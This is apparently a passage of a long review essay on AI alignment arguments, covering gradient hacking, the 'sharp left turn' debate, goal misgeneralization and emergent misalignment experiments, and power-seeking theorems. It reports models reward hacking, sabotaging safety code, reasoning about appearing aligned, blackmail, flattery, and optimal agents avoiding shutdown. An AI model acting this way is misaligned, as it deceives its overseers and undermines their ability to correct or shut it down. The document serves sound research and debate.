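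Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the distance. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. Most directions in its weight space make almost no difference to a given task, so the scores of the noisy copies contain no information about them. Gradient descent leaves the weights where they are in those directions. ES moves them at random, because an average over 30 random numbers is rarely exactly zero. The squared distance travelled should then be

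(learning rate)² × iterations × number of weights / number of copies

With the paper's settings, the predicted squared distance after the first task is 0.00075² × 100 × 4 billion / 30, or 7,500. This gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, the formula predicts 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after all four. The formula matches the ES measurements without using any information about the tasks, so nearly all of the movement under ES was random.

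The two-weight example showed the same effect on a much smaller scale, with mutation moving the weights in the direction that no training example depended on while SGD did not. By the same formula, reducing the wandering after the first task to the size of GRPO's whole update would take about 230,000 copies per iteration instead of 30. ES does become gradient ascent in a limit, but the people who use ES work very far from that limit.

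The two methods nevertheless reached similar accuracy on the tasks. Although their updates were almost perpendicular, Hoy and colleagues could move in a straight line between the weights of the two trained networks without a serious drop in performance.

It is less clear whether the wandering causes the forgetting. In the same experiments, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Running ES for 300 iterations per task instead of 100 clearly hurt performance on the earlier tasks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the HellaSwag result came from one model, one training task and a small training set, and that nobody has shown that distance in weight space causes forgetting. That seems right, although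 the random walk gives a reason to expect some damage if training runs long enough.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) goes further and calls plain ES ineffective and unstable for large language models, because random noise rarely finds a useful direction and the useless movement accumulates. The accuracy figures from Hoy and colleagues are evidence against the claim that it is ineffective. Other researchers are changing the algorithm. In *DART-ES* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues weight each training problem by how many of the noisy copies solve it, and report gains on a model with 14 billion weights. Each such change makes the method less like the simple version that the proofs describe.

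ES and GRPO have much more in common than evolution and SGD do, since both start from the same trained network and raise the same reward on the same questions. If they can still differ in how they exploit a reward and what they forget, then a proof about average direction can't show that evolution and SGD agree in these respects. Each property would need a separate argument, much as claims about black holes need a reason to think that short wavelengths don't matter.

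### From selfish genes to gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which a model steers its own training by behaving so that the updates leave its goals unchanged or change the model in a direction it prefers. Some writers look to biology for a precedent, and cite the equivalence of natural selection and gradient descent as a reason to take that precedent seriously.

The precedent is meiotic drive. Meiosis is how sexual organisms make eggs and sperm. An animal carries two versions of most genes, one from each parent, and each version normally has a 50 percent chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. In meiotic drive, one version is passed on more often than that. In mice, for example, a group of genes called the t haplotype in effect poisons sperm that lack it, so it reaches far more than half of a male's offspring.

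A gene that passes to more than half of its carrier's offspring can spread even though it harms the carrier. Suppose an ordinary mouse has 10 offspring, while a carrier has only 8 but passes the gene to 90 percent of them. The gene reaches 7.2 offspring on average, while each copy of the ordinary version in an ordinary mouse reaches 5. By analogy, a circuit inside a neural network might preserve itself, or spread its influence, at the expense of the network's performance.

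The equivalence doesn't support this argument, because meiotic drive breaks its assumptions. In the basic proof, each individual has one parent, so there are no eggs or sperm for a gene to enter more than half the time. The extended proof allows sex, but it assumes that a mutation's chance of spreading depends only on how it affects the organism's fitness. The driving gene lowers that fitness and spreads anyway. A population with meiotic drive can therefore move down its own fitness gradient, which the proof rules out on average. In the Price equation, meiotic drive appears in the transmission term, because the gene is more frequent in carriers' eggs or sperm than in the carriers themselves.

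Recombination, which reshuffles the two parents' chromosomes when an organism makes eggs or sperm, tends to break up groups of cheating genes that work together. For example, a gene that makes a poison gains nothing from it once it is separated from the gene for the matching antidote. The genes of the t haplotype stay together because a reversed stretch of chromosome stops them from recombining. Writers who make the comparison note that gradient descent has nothing like recombination. This doesn't expose training to the same kind of cheating, because a weight in a network has no rival version of itself and leaves no copies, so it can't gain by getting into more than its share of them. In Bartha's terms, this difference is a critical disanalogy.

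In a looser version of the argument, a circuit survives because any small change to it would raise the error. This can happen, but it doesn't require cheating. Gradient descent can get stuck this way at a poor arrangement, called a local minimum. Local minima are no reason to expect circuits to develop ever better defences against training, as genes have developed against other genes.

The argument that a whole model could hack its gradients if it understood its situation doesn't rely on an analogy with genetics. Reinforcement learning can't make an action more likely if the model never tries it, however much reward the action would have earned. A model that knew this could influence its own training by avoiding certain actions. The behaviour of mouse chromosomes is very little evidence of whether any model does this, so the question has to be tested in experiments on models.

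## Human evolution and the goals of trained AI systems

Writers on AI safety cite human evolution far more often than mouse chromosomes, and they draw two different conclusions from it. The more familiar one is that a trained AI's goals may not track its score, just as human desires no longer track reproduction. The other is that an AI's abilities may outgrow whatever made it behave well, just as human skills grew far beyond anything selection had tested and much behaviour that used to serve reproduction stopped serving it. Either conclusion could be true without the other, since an AI might acquire unintended goals with no sudden gain in ability, or gain abilities suddenly while its goals stayed sound.

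### Two arguments from one history

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for the argument about goals. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, searches for a system that scores well. Sometimes that system is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, which searches for plans that serve its own objective. The paper's example is a human being, with natural selection as the base optimizer.

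The argument about abilities is known as the "sharp left turn", a name Soares (2022) gave it in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects AI systems at some point to start working well in fields far from their training, as humans did when they, unlike chimpanzees, reshaped the world. He predicts that their alignment, their tendency to do what their developers intend, will not extend to those fields.

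| | Argument about goals | Argument about abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Natural selection on human ancestors | Natural selection on human ancestors |
| Result | People want things that used to go with reproduction, and mostly not reproduction itself | Human abilities grew enormously in a short time, and behaviour came apart from reproduction |
| Link | Selection and training both act on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour | The world corrects false beliefs in every field, but doesn't correct goals in the same way |
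| Conclusion | A trained AI may want something its developers didn't intend | An AI's abilities will extend far beyond its training, and its alignment won't |
| Premise that carries the weight | Training settles on a goal that differs from the intended one by enough to matter | AI development contains a leap like the human one, and alignment depends on conditions that the leap removes |

It is hard to dispute that selection can't favour one goal over another when both produce the same behaviour. A hunter-gatherer who ate ripe fruit because it tasted sweet would have left as many descendants as one who ate the same fruit in order to have more grandchildren. This doesn't settle whether training finds a goal that is *badly* wrong. The human case shows that this can happen, which is all Hubinger and colleagues needed. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim. *Unfalsifiable stories of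 doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their statement that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers trained it. One historical case can't support a probability that extreme. Supporting it would require an account of which goals training tends to find.

The argument requires both a leap in abilities and a reason why alignment would fail to keep up. Yudkowsky gives the reason in a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, and gradient descent corrects the cause. A goal that agrees with the score on every training example causes no failure, so nothing corrects it. Methods for learning about physics also work for biology, but a liking for sweet food that helped reproduction in one environment may not help it in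 another.

A community that stops having children shrinks, so reproduction does correct human goals, but this takes generations. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, gives monastic religion as an example, and thinks this control worked better when culture changed slowly. Developers can correct an AI much faster, provided they notice the problem and can still intervene.

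### The bottleneck in human learning

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope published the best-known objection to the sharp left turn. He accepts that human abilities increased suddenly, but thinks the cause was specific to evolution.

In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits its genes, which natural selection has changed only slightly. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.26 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Once humans could teach their children, some of the learning survived. If only one part in 10,000 did, culture would still add the equivalent of about 126,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times as fast as selection.

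On this account, individual brains had been improving gradually, but the improvement mattered little until culture let knowledge accumulate. Then it mattered enormously. AI developers have no comparable gain to expect from preserving what was learned, because they don't run billions of learning steps for each small design change and then delete the result. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process adjusts an inner learner. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer, but later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner-level computation.

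Developers train each new model from scratch, which resembles the loss of learning at death. But relatively little is lost, because each generation of models uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor were ten, recovering all the computation spent on earlier generations would add only about 11 percent to the computation used in the newest run.

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can't learn anything about their own cars from this. He allows that progress could be very fast, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new data for themselves. But these processes would differ from the one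 behind the human leap, and researchers can study them in current systems. Fast progress also isn't a sharp left turn unless alignment fails too.

Pope has a related objection to the argument about goals. People usually describe humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then deployed in another. He points out that brains keep learning from birth to death, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker are two learners who received different data. A difference between them therefore doesn't show one trained system changing its behaviour when its surroundings change. This is a good objection to the usual description, but it doesn't apply to every case. For example, a woman who grew up before the contraceptive pill existed and started taking it at thirty was a single learner whose existing desires led her to use a new option in a way that lowered her fitness.

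### How much the human leap counts as evidence

Pope's objection can be illustrated with made-up probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that some general cause makes learning systems leap in ability, and that this cause, if it exists, made the human leap certain. If humans had only a 5 percent chance of leaping without it, learning of the human leap should raise the 30 percent to about 90 percent. But if cultural transmission made the human leap 95 percent likely even without the general cause, the figure rises only to about 31 percent.

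Mowshowitz objects to the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. He argues that if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, everyone would be less worried about AI. What actually happened must therefore be a reason to worry more. This is logically correct, since the human leap would provide no evidence only if it were equally likely with and without a general cause. Pope replies that the imagined history is close to impossible, given how learning works. If so, the evidence exists but is very small.

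Mowshowitz's case is stronger when he sets the analogy aside. He argues that AI systems that do AI research, or create training data for their successors, are doing something similar to what humans did when they learned to teach one another. If such systems worked at human level but faster, and in many copies, he sees no reason why they wouldn't speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He also thinks Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human leap are too strict, because an inner optimizer could cause trouble without billions of times the computing power of the outer one. Pope answers that he meant those conditions only for a leap with the *same* cause as the human one. His answer doesn't rule out Mowshowitz's scenario, but that scenario now depends on claims about automated research, which people can check without studying human evolution.

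Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputes the 95 percent because he thinks Pope is too confident about what happened with culture. Animals had many ways of passing on more than genes, including imitation, parental teaching, hormones in the womb and altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, so there was already a broad channel for copying parents. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and the means existed, it is odd that animals did not evolve to do it sooner.

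Kulveit suggests another possible history, in which ideas and practices at some point began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. This started a second evolutionary search on top of the genetic one, and the second search led to fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. The capacity to absorb a lot of teaching could then be a result of culture rather than its cause, just as a chihuahua's temperament is a result of domestication and is little evidence of why people first kept wolves. To show how abrupt such a change could be, he imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits gives a tribe a 50 percent advantage. The tribe could have had ample means of teaching for ages before it found the string.

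Pope has an answer to the point about animals, which is that learning accumulates only through a channel whose contents keep increasing. A channel that carries a fixed amount gives each generation the same head start over its genes. A chick that copies its parents' song knows as much as they did, and its own chicks will know no more. This explains why earlier channels didn't produce a civilization, but it doesn't explain what made the human channel grow, which was Kulveit's question. Someone persuaded by Kulveit might lower the 95 percent to 50, and the human leap would then raise the 30 percent to about 46. Kulveit himself thinks we understand the human case too poorly to draw strong lessons from it for or against a sharp left turn.

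### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes accepts much of Pope's case but thinks it describes only part of what humans do. Scientific progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument concerns transmission, which language models already do well. Byrnes is interested in how people select ideas and build on them. If we lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data or an automatic proof checker. They can tell whether an idea makes sense, often before they have a proof.

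In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models couldn't learn in this open-ended way to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake within a conversation, but it didn't permanently revise what it knew. Models improved from one half-year to the next because humans supplied more layers, new data and better training methods. But humans themselves went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and without anyone upgrading them. Byrnes therefore thinks the leap is still to come, when AI systems can learn this way, though he expects it to be more gradual than a single training run.

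This reply implies that AI development has a bottleneck after all, but in a different place from the one Pope denied. It is also a claim about the technology of a particular time, so anyone who relies on it today needs to know how far current systems can add to their own knowledge without human help. The history of our species has no bearing on the answer.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training, so he replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. She designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to leave descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some innate drives, including an aversion to pain and a liking for sweetness, and tests the design in Africa. She then leaves, and returns in 2025 to find people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.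 Here, Ev corresponds to the programmers, a human lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to a trained AI.

The new version removes a mismatch, since genes are more like the program that sets up a learner than the weights of a trained network. But Ev adds no evidence, because she is imaginary and Byrnes decides what surprises her. He acknowledges that readers can give her many different goals that would have led to the same design. If she only wanted her creatures to be numerous, she might be pleased with the result. The story also depends on her absence, whereas developers can watch their systems, inspect their internal workings and retrain them. Byrnes calls supervision during operation an important difference, but he is pessimistic because he doubts that people can keep up with an AI that constantly invents options they had never considered.

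### Rival sources

Some critics of the argument about goals prefer to compare AI training to selective breeding rather than to human evolution, a comparison Boudry and Friederich also make. Dogs have lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond to human faces with a hormone involved in bonding. Most modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression. By analogy, AI developers would get roughly the dispositions they select for. But a vastly more intelligent dog might stay devoted to having a good owner and still replace us with a better one.

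Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training with a person's upbringing. Evolution can influence behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent and human learning both change the network that produces the behaviour. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too, so in this case the training has its intended result.

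That example leaves out children's innate social drives, such as a wish for approval, which make them receptive to other people's values. Byrnes thinks that our most cherished values ultimately come from such drives. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, which may partly play the same role, but the two sides disagree about whether it does. Byrnes also draws on human learning, but he reaches a much less reassuring conclusion than Barnett and colleagues. They consider one childhood in a stable culture, while he considers thousands of generations that keep transforming their own surroundings.

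Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, also draws the analogy from natural selection but disputes that humans departed from evolution's goal. Humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than four orders of magnitude. If success is measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans are an extraordinary success, whatever their motives for having sex. If intelligence usually led creatures to abandon reproduction, Cannell would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of earlier civilizations whose builders had died out, but they haven't found any.

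Commenters on his essay replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even at the expense of the species, rather than large populations. Suppose that carriers of a gene always leave 10 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but that each carrier makes life harder for everybody. If nobody carries the gene, the population grows by 20 percent a generation, and if everyone does, it shrinks by 21 percent. The gene still spreads to everyone, and the population dwindles. People who could raise more children and choose not to are failing if judged by relative frequency. One commenter put the world average at 2.3 births per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, while many rich countries are well below it.

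Cannell answers that humans count as a success on any reasonable measure, which is fair judging by the record so far. But Soares's claim was about what people want, and the population can be large even if people want something else. Natural selection also has no intentions that could settle which measure is right, whereas an AI developer does and may care about both results and motives, so both sides of this dispute could matter for AI.

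| Source | What plays the part of the score | What to expect from a trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, judged by human desires | Relative reproduction | Goals that come apart from the score in new conditions |
| Natural selection, judged by human numbers (Cannell) | Copies of human genes | A good outcome, even if individual goals don't match the score |
| Selective breeding | The breeder's choices | Roughly the selected traits, at least in familiar conditions |
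| Upbringing (Barnett and colleagues) | Approval and correction by others | Values close to those in the training data |
| A designer who goes away (Byrnes) | The designer's intention | Surprises that grow as the AI creates new options |

The row a writer chooses usually predicts their conclusion, and writers seldom defend the choice with more than a list of similarities. A better defence would name the feature that produces the result and show that training has it, as Bartha's test requires. But different rows share different features with training. Gradient descent sets the network's contents directly, like learning but unlike selection on genes. Developers choose what to reward, as breeders do, whereas parents have to work with a reward system that the child's genes have already fixed. If developers deploy an AI widely with little supervision, its situation begins to resemble that of Ev's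 creatures. The best source for an analogy may therefore depend on the claim.

Researchers can also justify their choice of source by testing what each one implies about the behaviour of existing networks. A source that did well on many such tests would be more trustworthy as a guide to future systems, though the tests might then make the source unnecessary.

### One difference, two opposite conclusions

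Yudkowsky and Soares concede more about these differences than their critics sometimes suggest. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that AI systems learn from very different data. They also doubt that evolution would produce human values again if it started over from jellyfish, and they recommend caution with biological analogies generally.

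The most important concession is that selection could shape the brain only through the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. The genome has about 3 billion bases, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or roughly a thousand times as much.

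Barnett and colleagues cite the same difference as a reason for optimism, because finer control should produce a closer match between training and behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and that with so little room in the genome, the simplest way to make them look friendly was to make them friendly. A network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without anything like friendship behind it. They compare this to predicting what a drunk person will say, which doesn't require being drunk.

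Both sides are partly right. More parameters allow more ways of producing the same behaviour, some of which involve bad motives or none. More data and finer correction rule out more of those ways. Which effect is larger depends on the training, and we can't learn the answer from evolution, because selection on genes had neither as large a space to search nor as much data. The concession also changes the role of the human case in the book's argument. The case can illustrate that a score doesn't determine a goal, but the expectation of disaster needs a different basis. The book's basis, in a passage Barnett and colleagues quote, is that many goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and most of them would turn out badly if the AI pursued them with great power. Saying "most" requires some way of weighting the possible goals, and human evolution doesn't provide one.

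Not every mismatch has to be disastrous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which is partly a review of the book, Carlsmith places his discussion within a plan for controlling both the motivations of AI systems and the options open to them. Under such a plan, how much harm an imperfect goal does depends partly on the AI's options.

### Whether any observation could count against the argument

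Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nothing seems able to refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained for it, but cite bad behaviour as support, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, ChatGPT flattering its users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such conduct is recognizably human, so it fits human drives better than alien ones. They add that anyone could dismiss a colleague's kindness in the same way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

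The asymmetry they complain about is partly defensible. A model trained to say that it is friendly will say so whether or not it has good goals, so the statement is weak evidence. Blackmail that nobody trained it to commit is stronger evidence. The cookie example also assumes what is in dispute, because we trust the colleague after long experience with other people, whose minds resemble his. Human history also shows that a drive can be dangerous without being alien.

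But anyone whose theory discounts all good behaviour needs to name an observation that would count against it. A natural candidate is good conduct in situations unlike anything in training, where acting well put the model at a disadvantage and it had no sign that anyone was watching. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people give AI systems new situations and tools every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone. This is some evidence of the right kind, although most of those situations are ordinary. The later intrusion into Hugging Face doesn't settle the matter, because it is unclear how the agents acquired their behaviour. Controlled experiments can provide better evidence, because the researchers decide what the training contains.

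### What training has produced in experiments

Early experiments confirmed the basic premise of the argument about goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right, still jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. Its abilities carried over to the new levels, but it appeared to have learned the wrong goal. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use.

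*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that trained beside an expert partner and learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that did everything in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it was losing reward.

These results show that a correct reward can produce an unintended goal in a network trained by gradient descent, so that claim no longer depends on the analogy with evolution. In the coin experiment, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the unintended goal much rarer. However, the agents were tiny by present standards, and the researchers knew in advance which two goals their training had failed to separate, whereas nobody has a complete list of the goals that fit a large language model's training data.

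An experiment on language models produced a result that neither side had predicted from its preferred analogy. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. When asked eight selected questions on unrelated topics, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model never did. In a control experiment, a model fine-tuned on examples where the user requested the same insecure code for a computer security class showed no such change.

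*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on bad medical advice and similar material gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and that the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traces the misalignment largely to internal features that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model.

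The claim that developers get what they train for fails in its simple form, because in these experiments they trained a model on bad code and got one with a bad character. But this result resembles human learning more than natural selection. The control experiment suggests that the model learned what the code implied about its author, much as a reader would, and selection on genes has no counterpart to that. Barnett and colleagues are therefore probably right that human learning is the closer analogy, at least for models trained on human text, but wrong to treat this as reassuring. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, so the experiments don't show that good data produces bad goals.

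*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a signal that its tests had passed. They then applied reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training, which they chose because they knew a model could cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned.

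Here the developers wanted working programs but rewarded programs that passed the tests, so the gap between score and intention arose in real training tasks, as the argument about goals requires. The result is limited because the researchers had told the model how to cheat and had picked tasks that allowed it. In some runs, they also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The same rewarded behaviour led to different dispositions depending on how the instructions described it. Knowledge about fitness and human desires would not have suggested this, because natural selection has no equivalent of instructions that tell an organism why a behaviour is rewarded.

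The same study also bears on the argument about abilities, because the model's skills covered more settings than its good conduct did. Ordinary safety training, which used conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Training on a wider range of situations largely fixed the problem, which suggests that good conduct can extend as far as skills do when developers know which situations to include.

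Nobody has produced a sharp left turn in an experiment. As evidence against one, Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven advances in capability. He expected none of the advances to make any of the techniques stop working, apart from problems that ordinary engineering could solve. Mowshowitz grants that this is some evidence, but the systems involved all had broadly similar abilities, and he defends the prediction that the techniques will fail at much higher levels of ability. A closer test would let a model extend its own knowledge for a long time without new data or redesign from its developers, and measure its behavior at regular intervals.

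## Power-seeking theorems: from optimal policies to trained agents

An older argument about AI behaviour doesn't rely on evolution. Whatever a system's goal, it can usually achieve more of it if it stays switched on and has money, computers and influence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove a mathematical conjecture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, an idea called instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that this projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make progress on the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) by proving a theorem about agents that act optimally. Much of the later debate is about how much of the theorem applies to trained networks.

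### Four end states

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several next states. Every state has a reward. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A policy is optimal if no other policy gets a higher total.

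In the smallest useful example, an agent can go left to state A or right to a junction, where it chooses between states B, C and D. It stays forever in whichever of these four end states it reaches. A could stand for being switched off. Suppose only the end states have rewards, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent is patient enough to ignore the extra step at the junction. The optimal policy is then to go to whichever end state has the reward of 4.

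There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards. A has the 4 in six of them, and B, C or D has it in the other 18, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of the assignments.

The proof works by swapping rewards. In any assignment where A is best, exchanging A's reward with B's makes B best, so the agent should go right. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. Swapping A with C or D instead gives six more each time, for a total of 18.

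The general theorem relies on a single swap of this kind. Its symmetry condition is that one part of an environment "contains a copy" of another, meaning that exchanging some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller part into something it could do in the larger part. This condition guarantees only that at least half of the permuted rewards favour the larger part or are indifferent. The 3/4 comes from having three swaps available, and Turner and colleagues left open whether more swaps always mean a stronger tendency.

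"Most reward functions" is defined in terms of orbits, where a reward function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. Within every orbit, optimal policies must favor the larger part of the environment for at least as many permutations as they favor the smaller part. The result therefore holds for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and also for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1,000. It requires no assumption about which sizes of reward are common, but it does count every permutation equally.

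In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, "game over" is a single state that the player can't leave, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. For most reward functions on these states, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions are very different from the game's score.

### More power is not always optimal

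Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient, being stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A choice between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three, it is 3/4. (This 3/4 is an amount of reward and has nothing to do with the 18 assignments out of 24.)

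It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power in this sense, though an early version of Turner's results had a related problem. In the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he withdrew a stronger claim because one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological". The published paper includes a counterexample with two actions. The first leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three places to settle. The second leads directly to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the third place is the best.

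### Does a trained network meet the premises?

The theorem applies directly to an optimal policy in a decision process with the required symmetry. Applying it to a trained network requires checking each premise separately.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks are rarely optimal, and in an appendix they describe a case where this reverses their result. Going left leads to two end states, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, so an optimal agent has more options there, but two of the three require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. An agent that learns by trial and error will in practice know of both end states on the left and only one on the right. If it aims for the best state it knows, and each is equally likely to be the best, it goes left in 2/3 of cases.

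A second problem is that the theorem concerns the reward function a policy optimizes, which may differ from the one used to train the network. The agent that ran past the coin in the goal misgeneralization experiment was pursuing something other than the reward. Applying the theorem to that agent would require permuting whatever it had learned to pursue.

Symmetry is easy to find when shutdown is a single state with no exit, but harder when actions have uncertain results, because the probabilities in the two parts of the environment must match exactly after the swap. If going left always reaches A, but each choice at the junction sometimes leads to the wrong end state, no relabelling makes the two sides correspond. A near match may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe which state it is in, which is often false for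 real tasks.

Equal counting is the premise that seems least likely to hold. Developers don't draw rewards from a hat. Suppose that each of the six assignments favouring A is w times as likely as each of the other 18. The probability that going right is optimal is then

18 / (18 + 6w)

| Relative likelihood w of an assignment that favours A | Probability that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90% |
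| 1 (equal counting) | 75% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 27 | 10% |

The value of w might be large if developers carefully reward a system for stopping on request, but below 1 if they reward only finished work, which a system can't produce when it is off. In the second case, equal counting understates the problem. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

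### Dropping optimality

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the first premise in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, some permutation of the parameter makes it favour B. In one of their examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and produces A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It produces B for five of the six numbers even though it doesn't maximize anything.

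The same is true of the four end states. Suppose an agent reaches the best one only 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. When A is best, it goes left with probability 0.7. When another state is best, it goes right with probability 0.9. So it still favours going right in 18 of the 24 assignments. An agent that always seeks the worst end state also goes right in 18 of them. The tendency comes from the number of end states and from counting every assignment equally, and evidently has little to do with competence.

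The new premise can fail, as it does in the paper's counterexample, a "stubborn" procedure that produces A whatever the parameter is. To apply the result to training, one could treat the reward function as the parameter and the whole training run as the procedure. The run is retargetable if exchanging the rewards of A and B reliably redirects the resulting agent. This is plausible for a small network learning a maze from scratch, but less clear for a language model that starts with strong habits from human text, since these may survive the exchange. The exchange also wouldn't redirect a system that never tries going right. The result still counts parameters equally, so the table above applies to it too.

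In a 2023 post about the retargetability result, Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the first paper because it might mislead readers into thinking that optimal policies are relevant to forecasting what reinforcement learning will produce. He was not objecting to the proof.

### Adding training

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár brought training into the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They suppose that training leaves an agent with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and that the agent then chooses, in a new situation, between shutting down and carrying on. Many goals fit the same training rewards, because those rewards don't determine how much the agent values states it has never visited.

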